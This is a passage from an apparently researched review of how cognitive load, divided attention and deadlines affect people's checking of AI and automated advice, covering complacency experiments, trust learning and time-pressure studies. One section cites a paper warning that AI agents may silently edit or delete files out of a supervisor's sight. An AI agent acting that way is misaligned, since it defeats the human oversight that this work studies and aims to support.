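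The face experiment is more relevant to the pharmacist, because in half of the cases students saw the word "false" before the face appeared. They knew in advance not to believe the smile, yet the interruption did as much harm as when they found out afterwards. This suggests that a warning about an AI's weak spot might not help a busy person. But the finding rests on only 18 judgments, because the analysis covered 18 students and each saw one interrupted false face with a warning beforehand. The students' warnings were also always correct, whereas the hospital's warning covers 100 patients a week, 80 of whom have correct doses.

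The figures for the faces also have another explanation. After an interruption, students identified 35% of the false smiles and called the other 65% true. They also called 65% of the true smiles true, so they could no longer tell the two apart. Students who had accepted every smile and failed to correct themselves might answer like this, but so might students who had forgotten the labels and guessed "true" about two-thirds of the time.

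Gilbert and colleagues addressed guessing in the experiment with invented words. Some statements in the memory test were new, and when students wrongly thought they had seen one before, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%). This counts against a general tendency to guess "true". The memory test for the faces included no new faces, so it doesn't allow the same check.

A third experiment involved no interruption. After learning facts about an imaginary animal, students correctly rejected 83.1% of false statements about it, but only 75.5% of those they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. Even an unhurried pharmacist may therefore find a wrong dose slightly more believable if she has skimmed it before considering whether it is right.

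Later experiments tested decisions rather than memory. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) had participants read about a criminal defendant and recommend a sentence. Labels marked the false statements. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in numbers that crawled across the screen. According to Read the Sequences, a website that recounts the experiment, participants without this extra task recommended an average of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look less serious. Among those who did the digit task, the longer average sentence was nearly twice the shorter one. In another of the 1993 experiments, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read about.

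Busy people also neglect corrections that come without a label. In *On Cognitive Busyness*, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) showed people someone behaving anxiously in a situation that would make most people anxious. Observers with no other task allowed for the situation when they judged the person's character, while those with a second task did not. None of these studies involved an AI, but knowing about the situation is a little like knowing an AI's error region, because both give people a reason to discount what they see.

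### Undecided people who have to answer

Other psychologists accept that load can make people treat false statements as true, but doubt that belief comes automatically. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that students had learned almost nothing from finding out that the statements about invented words were false. Learning that a twyrin isn't a doctor leaves open what a twyrin is. But learning that someone doesn't own a television suggests what sort of person he might be, and people can remember that instead of the false statement.

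Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students statements about people, each labelled true or false. Interrupting the students impaired their memory of which statements were false, but only for statements that were uninformative when false. In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. On average, they recognised a related word in 626 milliseconds after a statement they knew was true, 721 after one they knew was false, and 698 after one they didn't know to be true or false. If understanding a statement meant believing it, they should have responded as quickly after statements of unknown truth as after true ones.

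These samples are small, but they suggest that cognitive load should do more harm when an AI proposes a number than when it gives a yes or no. A pharmacist who knows that the AI has wrongly approved a bottle of pills knows to reject it, but one who knows that the AI's proposed dose of 50 mg is wrong still has to work out the right dose.

The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* discusses work by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, who used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. With trivia statements, cognitive load weakened memory for both "true" and "false" labels. With nonsense statements like those about the twyrin, it weakened memory only for "true" labels, the reverse of what Gilbert and colleagues would expect. The Psychonomic Society concludes that people label whatever is useful to remember in the context.

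The available answers also affect the results. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found that people leaned towards "true" when they had to choose between true and false, but not when they could say they were undecided. (The experiment with invented words had a "no information" button, but students were supposed to press it when no label had appeared, not when they were unsure.) Street and Kingstone (2017), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, argue that load leaves people undecided and that, if forced to answer, they make an informed guess from the context. As they predicted, the bias towards believing under load disappeared once participants could say they were unsure.

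This disagreement bears on the fourth premise of the argument, that knowing the error region doesn't by itself change the default. If people accept advice automatically, a warning can help only if they later make the effort to correct themselves, but if they are making an informed guess, it can change the guess itself. An ordinary error region would not show which explanation is right, because the AI is usually correct even there. It is right for most kidney patients, so a pharmacist who had to guess should accept its dose whether or not she remembered the warning. A better test would use a region where the AI is usually wrong, like the subgroups in the study by Cabrera and colleagues where it was right 20% of the time. Under load, people who guessed from context would reject the advice in that region, while people who accepted advice automatically would still follow it.

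Software that lets people postpone a case could also help researchers tell these explanations apart. An undecided pharmacist would put the prescription aside, but one who had already accepted the dose would have no reason to.

### When the fast answer is the right one

Dual-process theorists used to describe fast thinking as unconscious, automatic and prone to bias, and slow thinking as conscious, controlled and correct. Keren and Schul object that these features don't reliably occur together, and Melnikoff and Bargh also reject two neatly aligned types. Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. They now define the fast type only as processes that run by themselves once triggered, and the slow type only as processes that need working memory. They consider it a fallacy to infer the type of process from its speed, or to blame every bias on the fast type.

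These concessions limit what an experiment on AI advice can show. A pharmacist who accepts a dose in two seconds may have compared it with a table she has memorized, so a short response time doesn't prove she skipped the check. A deadline and a second task also aren't interchangeable, because the task occupies working memory while the deadline only limits the time to use it.

De Neys later found evidence against the idea that good answers generally come from slow corrections. He and Bence Bago gave logical puzzles to hundreds of people in four experiments. The British Psychological Society reports that people often found the logical answer intuitively, and that it was rather rare for deliberation to overturn a wrong intuition. The finding is compatible with his earlier experiment, in which many students solved the conflict problems despite the dots, but it implies that preventing deliberation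 does less damage to people whose first answer is already right.

Evans and Stanovich count rules as fast processes once people have practised them until they are automatic. A rule about an AI's weak spot could also become automatic, and checking might then become the pharmacist's default for kidney patients. If she checked every kidney patient's dose in her quiet weeks, she would practise the rule about 100 times a week, whereas reading a memo gives her no practice.

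Practice probably wouldn't protect all five steps between knowing and acting. Recalling the AI's weak spot, noticing that a patient falls within it and deciding to check could all become one quick response to a familiar cue. Working out a dose for someone on nine drugs would still take working memory. So a well-practised pharmacist under load might start checks as selectively as ever but complete fewer of them correctly. If an experiment recorded only her final answers, she would seem to have stopped using her knowledge.

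A habit can also become a liability when the AI changes. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it contains useful cues that people have practised responding to. Suppose an update corrected the doses for kidney patients but introduced errors in those for children. Out of habit, the pharmacist would check the wrong patients' doses when she was too busy to reconsider.

### Speeding up, filtering and changing strategy

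Payne, Bettman and Johnson offer a different account of decisions under time pressure, in which people choose among several strategies by weighing accuracy against effort, much as in the rule for when to check. When time runs short, people first work faster. If that isn't enough, they focus on the most important information. They switch to a simpler strategy only under greater pressure.

Suppose the pharmacist has 40 suggested doses, 10 of them for kidney patients, and wants to spend 40 seconds checking each. That would take almost 27 minutes. With 20 minutes, she can still check them all by spending 30 seconds on each. With five minutes, she can check the kidney patients' doses at that pace and accept the other 30 unchecked. With one minute, she might check the doses for two patients on especially dangerous drugs and accept the rest.

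In this example, time pressure first makes her more selective and then less so. She checks both groups equally when she has 20 minutes, but when she has five, she checks all of the kidney patients and none of the others. The default-interventionist account gives no reason to expect this increase in selectivity. It implies that extra pressure makes a correction less likely for any patient, so that her checking should decline inside the error region as well as outside it.

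| What researchers could observe | If people fall back on a default | If people adapt their strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking as the deadline tightens in several steps | Declines inside and outside the error region | Declines outside the region first |
| What people look at before accepting wrong advice | Little besides the advice | A few pieces of information that they consider important |
| Effect of higher stakes under the same load | Small, if the load fills working memory | More checking, mainly inside the error region |

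Observing how people respond to higher stakes would do the least to distinguish the accounts, because Evans and Stanovich also expect motivated people to reason more if they have the capacity. Observing what people look at would help more, and hospital software could record whether the pharmacist opened the lab results and how long she spent on them. But the adaptive account makes its distinctive predictions only if people remember what matters. If a phone call makes the pharmacist forget the warning, she may filter information as sensibly as before and still leave out the kidney value.

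The two accounts can also predict the same behavior. At the one-minute deadline, accepting nearly everything could be a default or a deliberate last resort, so comparing unlimited time with one very short deadline wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. Even with several deadlines, group averages could mislead. If half of the participants stopped checking and the other half continued as before, the average would be the same as if everyone had halved their checks. Researchers would need to follow each person across the deadlines to see whether their checking decreased gradually or stopped all at once.

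## Divided attention: monitoring an AI while doing other tasks

A second task can keep people from checking an AI even when they have no deadline. The best-known evidence comes from aviation, where researchers have long worried that pilots stop watching their instruments once a computer also monitors those instruments. In the classic experiments, the automation acts on its own and the person has to notice when it fails. The pharmacist would be in a similar position if the AI sent doses straight to the wards and she had to spot the wrong ones between phone calls. These experiments bear on the second premise of the argument from scarce effort, that cognitive load and deadlines make effort scarce.

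### Three tasks on one screen

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, appears to describe the first experiment step by step. The 24 participants in the first experiment had three tasks in separate windows of one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges. A computer did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

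The gauge pointers moved constantly around the middle. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction. If the computer detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

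Everyone completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. For the first ten blocks, one group worked with a computer of constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block for half the group and 9 for the other half. The second group's computer alternated between catching 14 and 9 from one block to the next, so both groups had the same average number of malfunctions left to find. In the last two blocks, the computer caught none for either group.

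After ten minutes of practicing all three tasks by hand, participants in both groups learned that the computer would take over the gauges, so they should concentrate on the target and the fuel. They were also warned that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Because nobody gave them a way to predict which malfunctions it would miss, they had no error region to use, and the experiment can't show whether multitasking makes people less selective.

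In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. In every later block, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the group with constant reliability stayed low, with no significant difference between participants whose computer was steadily good and those whose computer was steadily poor. When the computer stopped working, the constant-reliability participants improved but never matched the other group's detection rate.

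The 1993 paper adds a comparison with people who only watched the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. So people seem to miss so many failures only when they have other tasks. The comparison doesn't show why those tasks had this effect, though. Someone looking at the target can't read a gauge in another window, however much mental effort she has to spare. Removing the other tasks freed people's eyes as well as their minds, and left them nothing else to concentrate on.

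The other tasks were not enough on their own to cause poor monitoring either. People whose computer's reliability kept changing had just as much to do, yet they caught more than four in five failures once they had some experience. They also did not track the target or manage the fuel significantly worse than the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that the attitude hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Someone who has seen the automation get worse has less chance to form such an attitude. If this is right, busy people do adjust their monitoring to what they have learned about a system, which is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that knowing an error region doesn't by itself change what people do by default. But these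 participants had learned about the system by working through good and bad periods. The verbal warning that everyone received is more like the hospital's memo, and despite that warning, the group whose automation stayed the same did not keep watching it.

### More reliable automation

Most cockpit automation is much more reliable than a computer that misses two malfunctions in every 16. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used more realistic levels of reliability in two studies. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated displays, and one test was whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored worse when the automation was more reliable, when they had more experience with it, and when the monitoring was more complex. Bailey and Scerbo studied failures that operators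 don't anticipate, so their results provide little evidence about weaknesses that operators already know about. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, reports two studies so similar that they are probably the same ones. He adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse.

Other studies have also found the effect of unchanging reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people who weren't pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training and found more complacency when the automation's reliability was high and constant. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces the effect in a computer simulation of learning, along with the effects of changing reliability and task complexity. A simulated network is not affected by fatigue or by decisions about whether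 a check is worth the effort, so people could monitor less simply because of what they have learned from a system that usually works.

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), a related classic, studied how trust affects people's decisions to intervene in a simulated industrial process. Lee and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant, and their results did not match the original pattern. The experiments on missed failures measured something else, so this doesn't undermine them, but it is a reason to be careful about using trust to explain their results.

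### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had usually treated separately. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, as well as teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

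In their model, both problems come from how people allocate attention. The attention they give the automation depends on the person, the situation and the automation, and these factors interact over time. Suppose the pharmacist tends to trust software, ward staff keep phoning her, and the AI has been right all morning. Each of these makes her less likely to look up the next kidney value. If she doesn't look and hears of no harm, she has a little more reason not to look the next time. The AI is right for 80 of every 100 kidney patients, so not looking will usually cause no harm.

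Lapses of attention can lead to two types of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it, as participants did when the green light stayed on. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the pharmacist would if she accepted an overdose that the AI suggested.

This model is compatible with the argument from scarce effort but doesn't depend on it, since the pharmacist may have plenty of energy and still be attending to the phone. However, competition between tasks can't fully explain automation bias, because Lyell and Coiera found that the bias also occurs in single tasks when advice is complicated to verify.

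Practice doesn't help, even though a well-practised rule can become automatic, because a person who spends hours flying with reliable automation mostly practises flying and leaving the automation alone, not checking it. Telling people that a system is imperfect doesn't show them where to look, so the failure of that instruction doesn't show whether a warning about a specific weakness would work.

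### Looking without seeing

Some people follow wrong advice even after looking at the data that contradict it, as in the experiments Lyell and colleagues cite. Researchers call this "looking without seeing" and have observed it by recording eye movements or which information people open on a screen.

An eye tracker can show that the pharmacist's gaze rested on the kidney value for half a second while she was talking to the ward, but not whether she took the number in. She may never have registered it, which is the only case that strictly counts as looking without seeing. She may also have read it without connecting it to the dose, or connected the two and assumed that the AI had already allowed for poor kidney function. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by blanking the screen straight after the decision and asking people what the value was, what it implied for the dose and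 why they accepted the suggestion.

The distinction matters for measuring selectivity. If hospital software counted every opened lab report as a check, the pharmacist could seem as selective on a busy day as on a quiet one, even though the phone call kept her from using the reports she opened. Load would have made her checks less likely to catch an error without changing how often she checked. Making the kidney value more prominent would help if she hadn't noticed it, but not if she had noticed it and trusted the AI to have used it.

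### How often should a person look?

Calling people complacent implies that they should have monitored more. The manual for coding incidents in NASA's aviation safety database made this explicit by defining complacency in terms of an *unjustified* assumption that all is well. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that experiments on complacency had not established what good monitoring would look like. If a system rarely fails and other tasks need attention, the best strategy may be to check it only occasionally. Someone who follows that strategy will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. The objection is especially strong against Singh and colleagues' definition of complacency as an inability to detect a malfunction.

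The flight simulator shows how much a judgment of someone's monitoring depends on the standard used. Each malfunction stayed visible for ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, could have caught them all. The table is based on the assumption that a glance always reveals a malfunction if there is one.

| The computer | Malfunctions left to the person per block | Glances needed per malfunction caught |
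|---|---|---|
| Catches 14 of 16 | 2 | 30 |
| Catches 9 of 16 | 7 | about 9 |
| Has stopped working | 16 | about 4 |

Suppose each glance at the gauges slightly worsens a person's tracking, and catching one malfunction makes up for 20 glances. Then she should watch the gauges constantly when the computer catches 9 malfunctions and ignore the gauges when it catches 14. If a catch makes up for 50 glances, she should watch constantly in both cases. The participants had no such number to go by. The experimenters told them to concentrate on the other tasks and also to catch everything the computer missed.

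*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides such a standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention and finds that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties. This supports the claim that they were complacent only if one accepts the model's penalties.

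The objection applies most strongly to Bailey and Scerbo's findings, because a person who monitored sensibly would also look less often at a more reliable system. She might look less often at a complex display too, since each look would take longer.

The difference between the two groups in the 1992 report is harder to reconcile with optimal sampling. The computer left both groups the same average number of malfunctions to catch, and the group that caught more of them didn't do significantly worse at anything else. The other group could apparently have caught more with little or no harm to its other tasks, although with 24 participants a small decline could have gone unnoticed. People whose computer keeps changing do have an extra reason to look, which is to find out how well it is currently working. That explains why they looked more, but not why the others missed malfunctions they could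 apparently have caught while doing their other tasks about as well.

Participants' performance after the computer stopped working is even harder to defend. A person then needed only about four glances per catch, and the red light, which had come on at least nine times in every block, never came on again. Yet participants who had grown used to an unchanging computer still lagged behind for the remaining 20 minutes. Optimal sampling also does not fully justify looking without seeing, because it can justify looking less often but not missing what is in view.

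The objection is weaker for the pharmacist, because she knows where most of the AI's errors are. Even someone who rarely checks the AI should mostly check there. A study that told participants where most errors occur could use this as a standard without having to measure how much each check takes away from their other tasks.

### Learning less while busy

Cognitive load might also prevent people from learning where, or how often, an AI fails. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. For each ship, students chose one of six categories, then saw the adviser's answer and accepted or rejected it. After learning the correct answer, they estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time.

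The adviser's reliability changed during most versions of the task, and nobody told the students when. In one version, it started at 90%, fell to 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. Students in that experiment knew that the adviser had been 90% reliable in the past, while those in the other two experiments did not. In all three, students' estimates of the adviser's reliability moved towards the true level but lagged behind it, and the adviser's latest answers strongly influenced those estimates.

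One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compare, the delta rule, produces both the lag and the influence of recent answers. After each answer, the person moves her estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *a* sets how fast she learns. Suppose *a* is 0.1, her estimate is 90%, and the adviser's reliability falls to 30%. After ten more ships, her estimate will be about 51% on average. If she gave every past answer equal weight, as in a Bayesian model others have proposed, the estimate would still be 78%.

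The students had no second task, so we can only guess how load affects this learning. Busy people may miss some of the feedback. If the person in the example missed half of it, her estimate after ten ships would be about 65%, and she would keep trusting a failing adviser for longer.

Someone who learns by the delta rule could also lose knowledge of an error region. Suppose the pharmacist starts by believing, correctly, that 20% of the doses for kidney patients are wrong. The chance that the next ten of these doses are all correct is about one in nine. If they are, and she finds out each time that the dose was correct, her estimate falls to 7%, below the AI's overall error rate of 8%. A slower learner would keep a high estimate for longer, but would also take longer to notice if an update to the AI had fixed the problem.

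She finds out whether a dose was right mainly by checking it. In the busy week when she stopped being selective, she checked the doses of 25 kidney patients and found 5 errors. If she counts the 75 unchecked doses as correct, the error rate for kidney patients seems to be 5%, not 20%. A check in a quiet hour was worth making only if the chance of an error was above 10%, so after one busy week she might skip these checks even in the next quiet hour. She could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors by the 25 doses she checked.

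The kind of experience people have with an aid may matter as well as the amount. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a fault-diagnosis task and varied how long people had worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. Failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. Someone too busy to notice failures would therefore miss the experiences that do most to correct their view of the aid.

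*How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (August 2026) tests whether cognitive load affects some of the ways people update their trust in an AI more than others. According to its subtitle, there is evidence that it does. The effect on trust would depend on which ways are affected. If load interfered with learning from the AI's errors but not from its successes, busy people's trust would drift upwards even if the AI never improved, whereas if it interfered with both equally, their trust would mostly just change more slowly.

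### Aviators who could switch automation on

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, separates trust from reliance in a descendant of the 1990s simulator. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, handled four tasks at once. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it if their performance dropped too low. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Training covered the tasks and the controls, and the report mentions no instruction about where the automation would fail.

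Aviators rated their workload higher when they followed a prompt to switch on the automation (20.78 on average) than when they didn't (15.85). Ranes and colleagues call following a prompt "compliance", but it doesn't mean accepting a wrong answer. Greater use of automation was associated with better scores, so a busy aviator who followed a prompt was probably making a good decision. Because the study didn't assign people to follow prompts, a difficult moment could have both raised the rating and made help more attractive.

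Neither general trust in technology nor trust in this automation predicted how much the aviators used it. Its reliability made no significant difference either. The aviators may have been complacent, but they also had little chance to tell 70% reliability from 90% in a five-minute trial. The students classifying ships needed many rounds of explicit feedback to approach the true figure. With only 17 aviators, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

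The aviators switched on automation for managing resources in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking a target in 51, but for monitoring the system in only 24. Participants in the 1992 experiment had no such choice, because the computer always handled the gauges. Using automation did not lower the aviators' workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working well.

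### Supervising several AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and can use other software. People who supervise them may have several automated systems to watch at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents don't support this kind of supervision. A supervisor pursues her own goal while approving the agents' actions and judging whether they are safe. She has to keep track of each agent's plan, what it has done and what it is doing now. The records that would help her are long, and agents produce them faster than she can read.

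The paper is an argument based on earlier research, not an experiment, and some of its evidence is self-reported. People who supervise agents say they find it hard to stay engaged, and several sources describe "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests without paying much attention. These accounts describe how the work feels, but they don't measure how many harmful actions people approve or whether they would approve fewer if they had less to do.

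A programmer with five agents, each asking for approval every three minutes, would get 100 requests an hour. Even if she did nothing else, she would have only 36 seconds for each. But if she knew that the agents make most of their serious mistakes when they change the database, and only 10 of the 100 requests were for such changes, she could spend two minutes on each of those and still have 40 minutes for the other requests and her own work. Knowing where the serious mistakes occur would make the job manageable, provided that she could tell which requests involve the database changes.

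That may be hard, because a request to run a script might not show that the script changes the database, and to find out she would have to interrupt her own work and recall what that agent was trying to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming code was correct if it passed its tests. They also note that governance frameworks require overseers to understand a system's limitations but include little about whether people can use that understanding at each decision.

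The flight simulator results give some reason to worry about the programmer, since a long run of harmless requests resembles the unchanging computer. But a faulty gauge corrected itself after ten seconds, and a request for approval can wait until she finishes what she is doing. If she handles requests one at a time, she loses some of the agents' speed but no longer has to divide her attention. This only works for actions that the agents ask about. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may also edit or delete files silently, and to catch that as it happens, she would have to keep watching all five agents.

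## Time limits and reliance on AI advice

A programmer can leave an agent's request until she has time for it, but a passport officer with a queue or a doctor in an emergency room has to decide soon. The second premise of the argument from scarce effort is that cognitive load and deadlines make effort scarce. This is plausible for deadlines, which limit time by definition. But experiments have given conflicting answers about how people short of time use an AI's advice.

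### Stopping with less evidence

Psychologists often describe hurried choices with a diffusion model. A person gathers evidence bit by bit, some of it misleading, and keeps a running total until it reaches one of two boundaries. Suppose the AI is wrong. The boundary at +h then stands for the right answer and the one at −h for the AI's answer. The total drifts towards the right answer at rate m, which reflects how good the evidence is, while random noise (with a variance of one per unit of time) pushes it back and forth. If the AI's advice is already on the screen, the total may start at −b, which gives the AI's answer a head start of b. The chance that the person ends up with the AI's answer is

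P(accept the error) = (e^(2mb) − e^(−2mh)) / (e^(2mh) − e^(−2mh))

A deadline makes people settle for less evidence, which lowers h. With m = 1 and b = 0.5, cutting h from 2 to 1 shortens the average decision from 2.3 units of time to 0.8 but raises the chance of accepting the error from about 5% to 36%. With no head start (b = 0), the chance rises from about 2% to 12%. Haste therefore increases errors even in people who treat the AI's answer like any other, but it increases them more in people who lean towards that answer from the start.

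Knowing the error region should change the head start, b. For someone who weighs the evidence correctly, h determines how sure she is when she stops, about 98% sure for h = 2 and 88% for h = 1 (still with m = 1). The right head start for her is half the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance that the AI is right in this kind of case. The table applies this to the pharmacist when the suggested dose is wrong.

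| What she has in mind about the AI | b | Accepts the wrong dose, unhurried (h = 2) | Accepts the wrong dose, hurried (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is right for 92% of all patients | 1.22 | 21% | 100% |
| It is right for 80% of kidney patients | 0.69 | 7% | 53% |
| It is right in only 20% of cases like this | −0.69 | under 1% | 2% |

In the first row, the hurried pharmacist accepts every dose without looking, because her starting confidence of 92% already exceeds the 88% she requires. If she remembers the hospital's warning, she starts at 80% and has to look at the patient's record. She still starts out expecting the AI to be right, because it usually is, even for kidney patients. She would expect it to be wrong only in cases where it mostly is, like the subgroups in the study by Cabrera and colleagues.

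Remembering the warning lowers her error rate by 14 percentage points when she has time and by 47 when she is rushed. In this model, a deadline makes knowledge of an error region more valuable, though one might expect the opposite from the argument from scarce effort. But she has to recall the warning before she starts weighing the evidence. If the rush prevents that, the first row applies to her.

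Other time limits worsen the evidence, which lowers m. This happens if a picture vanishes after two seconds but the person can take as long as she likes to answer. Halving m while leaving h at 2 and b at 0.5 raises the chance of accepting the error from 5% to 21% and lengthens the average decision from 2.3 to 3.3 units of time. With a strict cut-off, some people will have reached neither boundary when the time runs out, and the researcher has to decide how to count them.

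### Advice before or after one's own answer

AI advice should influence people most when they see it before they have thought about the case. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people the advice at the start with showing it after they had answered, when they could still change their minds. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used a list of rules to choose a medicine for each alien's symptoms. The rules and symptoms stayed on the screen throughout.

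The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one that still worked 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The type of recommendation was random, so the AI had no error region that participants could have known about. Participants under time pressure saw one clock counting down the whole session and another counting down 60 seconds for each alien. When the second clock reached zero, it turned red and continued into negative numbers, but nothing else happened.

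In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the clocks. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance (giving the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong) rose from 41% without the clocks to 59% with them (p = 0.008). Among those who answered first, it rose less, from 36% to 44%. Swaroop and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, but stop adjusting sooner under time pressure. In the diffusion model, this corresponds to a positive b and a fall in h.

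The extra overreliance did these participants little harm. For those who saw the advice first, the average score per alien fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the time per alien fell from 76 seconds to 41. Over 20 minutes, that comes to about 29 aliens instead of 16, and a total score of about 22 instead of 12. Half of the bad recommendations were also for medicines that worked and earned half a point, and participants could easily confirm this. Someone who did so and moved on had checked the advice but hadn't looked for a better medicine. By the rule for when to check, moving on may well have been the right decision.

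Time pressure can also make people rely on an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues summarise a study by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which people gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then reconsidered. The study shortened the time before the first answer and the time to reconsider separately. Less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance on the AI, while less time before the first answer did not consistently increase it. The effects depended on the task.

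The same arithmetic can explain the drop. Someone who has already answered gives her own answer the head start. Suppose that answer is wrong and the AI is right. With m = 1 and b = 0.5, cutting h from 2 to 1 lowers the chance that she accepts the AI's correct advice from 95% to 64%. A person who stops thinking early tends to stay close to the answer she started with, whether it was the AI's or her own.

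### When the evidence disappears

At passport checks, people compare faces under time pressure with a computer's help. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 online participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer of their own, without seeing the faces again.

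Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs, but not which pairs it was likely to get wrong. Its errors did have a pattern, because the researchers mostly chose pairs that were close calls for a real recognition system. Nobody told the participants about this pattern. People typically take five or six seconds on such a pair without a time limit, so the ten-second limit probably didn't constrain them much.

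Participants changed their answer on 14.8% of the pairs they saw for ten seconds and 17.7% of those they saw for two. The paper's title calls this an increase in reliance, but Hua and colleagues also give a simpler reason, which is that people whose first answers are worse will disagree more often with an accurate system and so have more chances to switch. First answers were right about 68% of the time after ten seconds and 63% after two.

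If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the system was right, a rough calculation puts disagreement with the system at about 35% of the ten-second pairs and 39% of the two-second pairs. Almost every change of answer was towards the system, so people switched in about 42% of the disagreements after ten seconds and 45% after two. More than half of the overall increase in switching would therefore have occurred even if people had been no more willing to follow the system, because they disagreed with it more often.

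On the pairs that the system got wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones at every display time. The loss was not significantly larger at shorter display times, contrary to Hua and colleagues' prediction, but each participant saw only two of the system's errors at each display time. Accuracy on these pairs fell by 31% of its initial level with ten seconds, 45% with five and 44% with two, which is broadly consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it. Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier version with a different face test. Its results also followed the predicted pattern but were not significant, perhaps because participants found the faces too easy.

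Whether participants switched to the system's answer seems to have depended more on how sure they felt than on whether the system was right. Those who said their first answer was a guess switched on 30% of the pairs the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong, while those who were definitely sure switched on 6.7% of each. Once the photographs had gone, participants could check the system's answer only against their memory. The pharmacist can reopen the lab results for as long as the queue allows, so a deadline could lead her to skip a check that Hua's participants didn't have.

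Two earlier studies by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey also used visual search tasks. Hua and colleagues report that in a luggage-screening task, time pressure harmed people's performance when they worked alone but not when they had an automated aid. People may still have relied on the aid more under time pressure, since seeing less and following the aid more could have cancelled out. In the other study, people with a highly reliable aid searched medical X-rays less under time pressure. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of greater reliance, but people with less time can't search as much, whatever they think of the aid.

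### More weight on the advice, but no more overturned answers

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, cite earlier research that found both greater dependence on automation under time pressure (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2008) and less (Rieger and Manzey). Their own experiment produced a different kind of mixed result.

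In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed, but the experts could still submit late answers.

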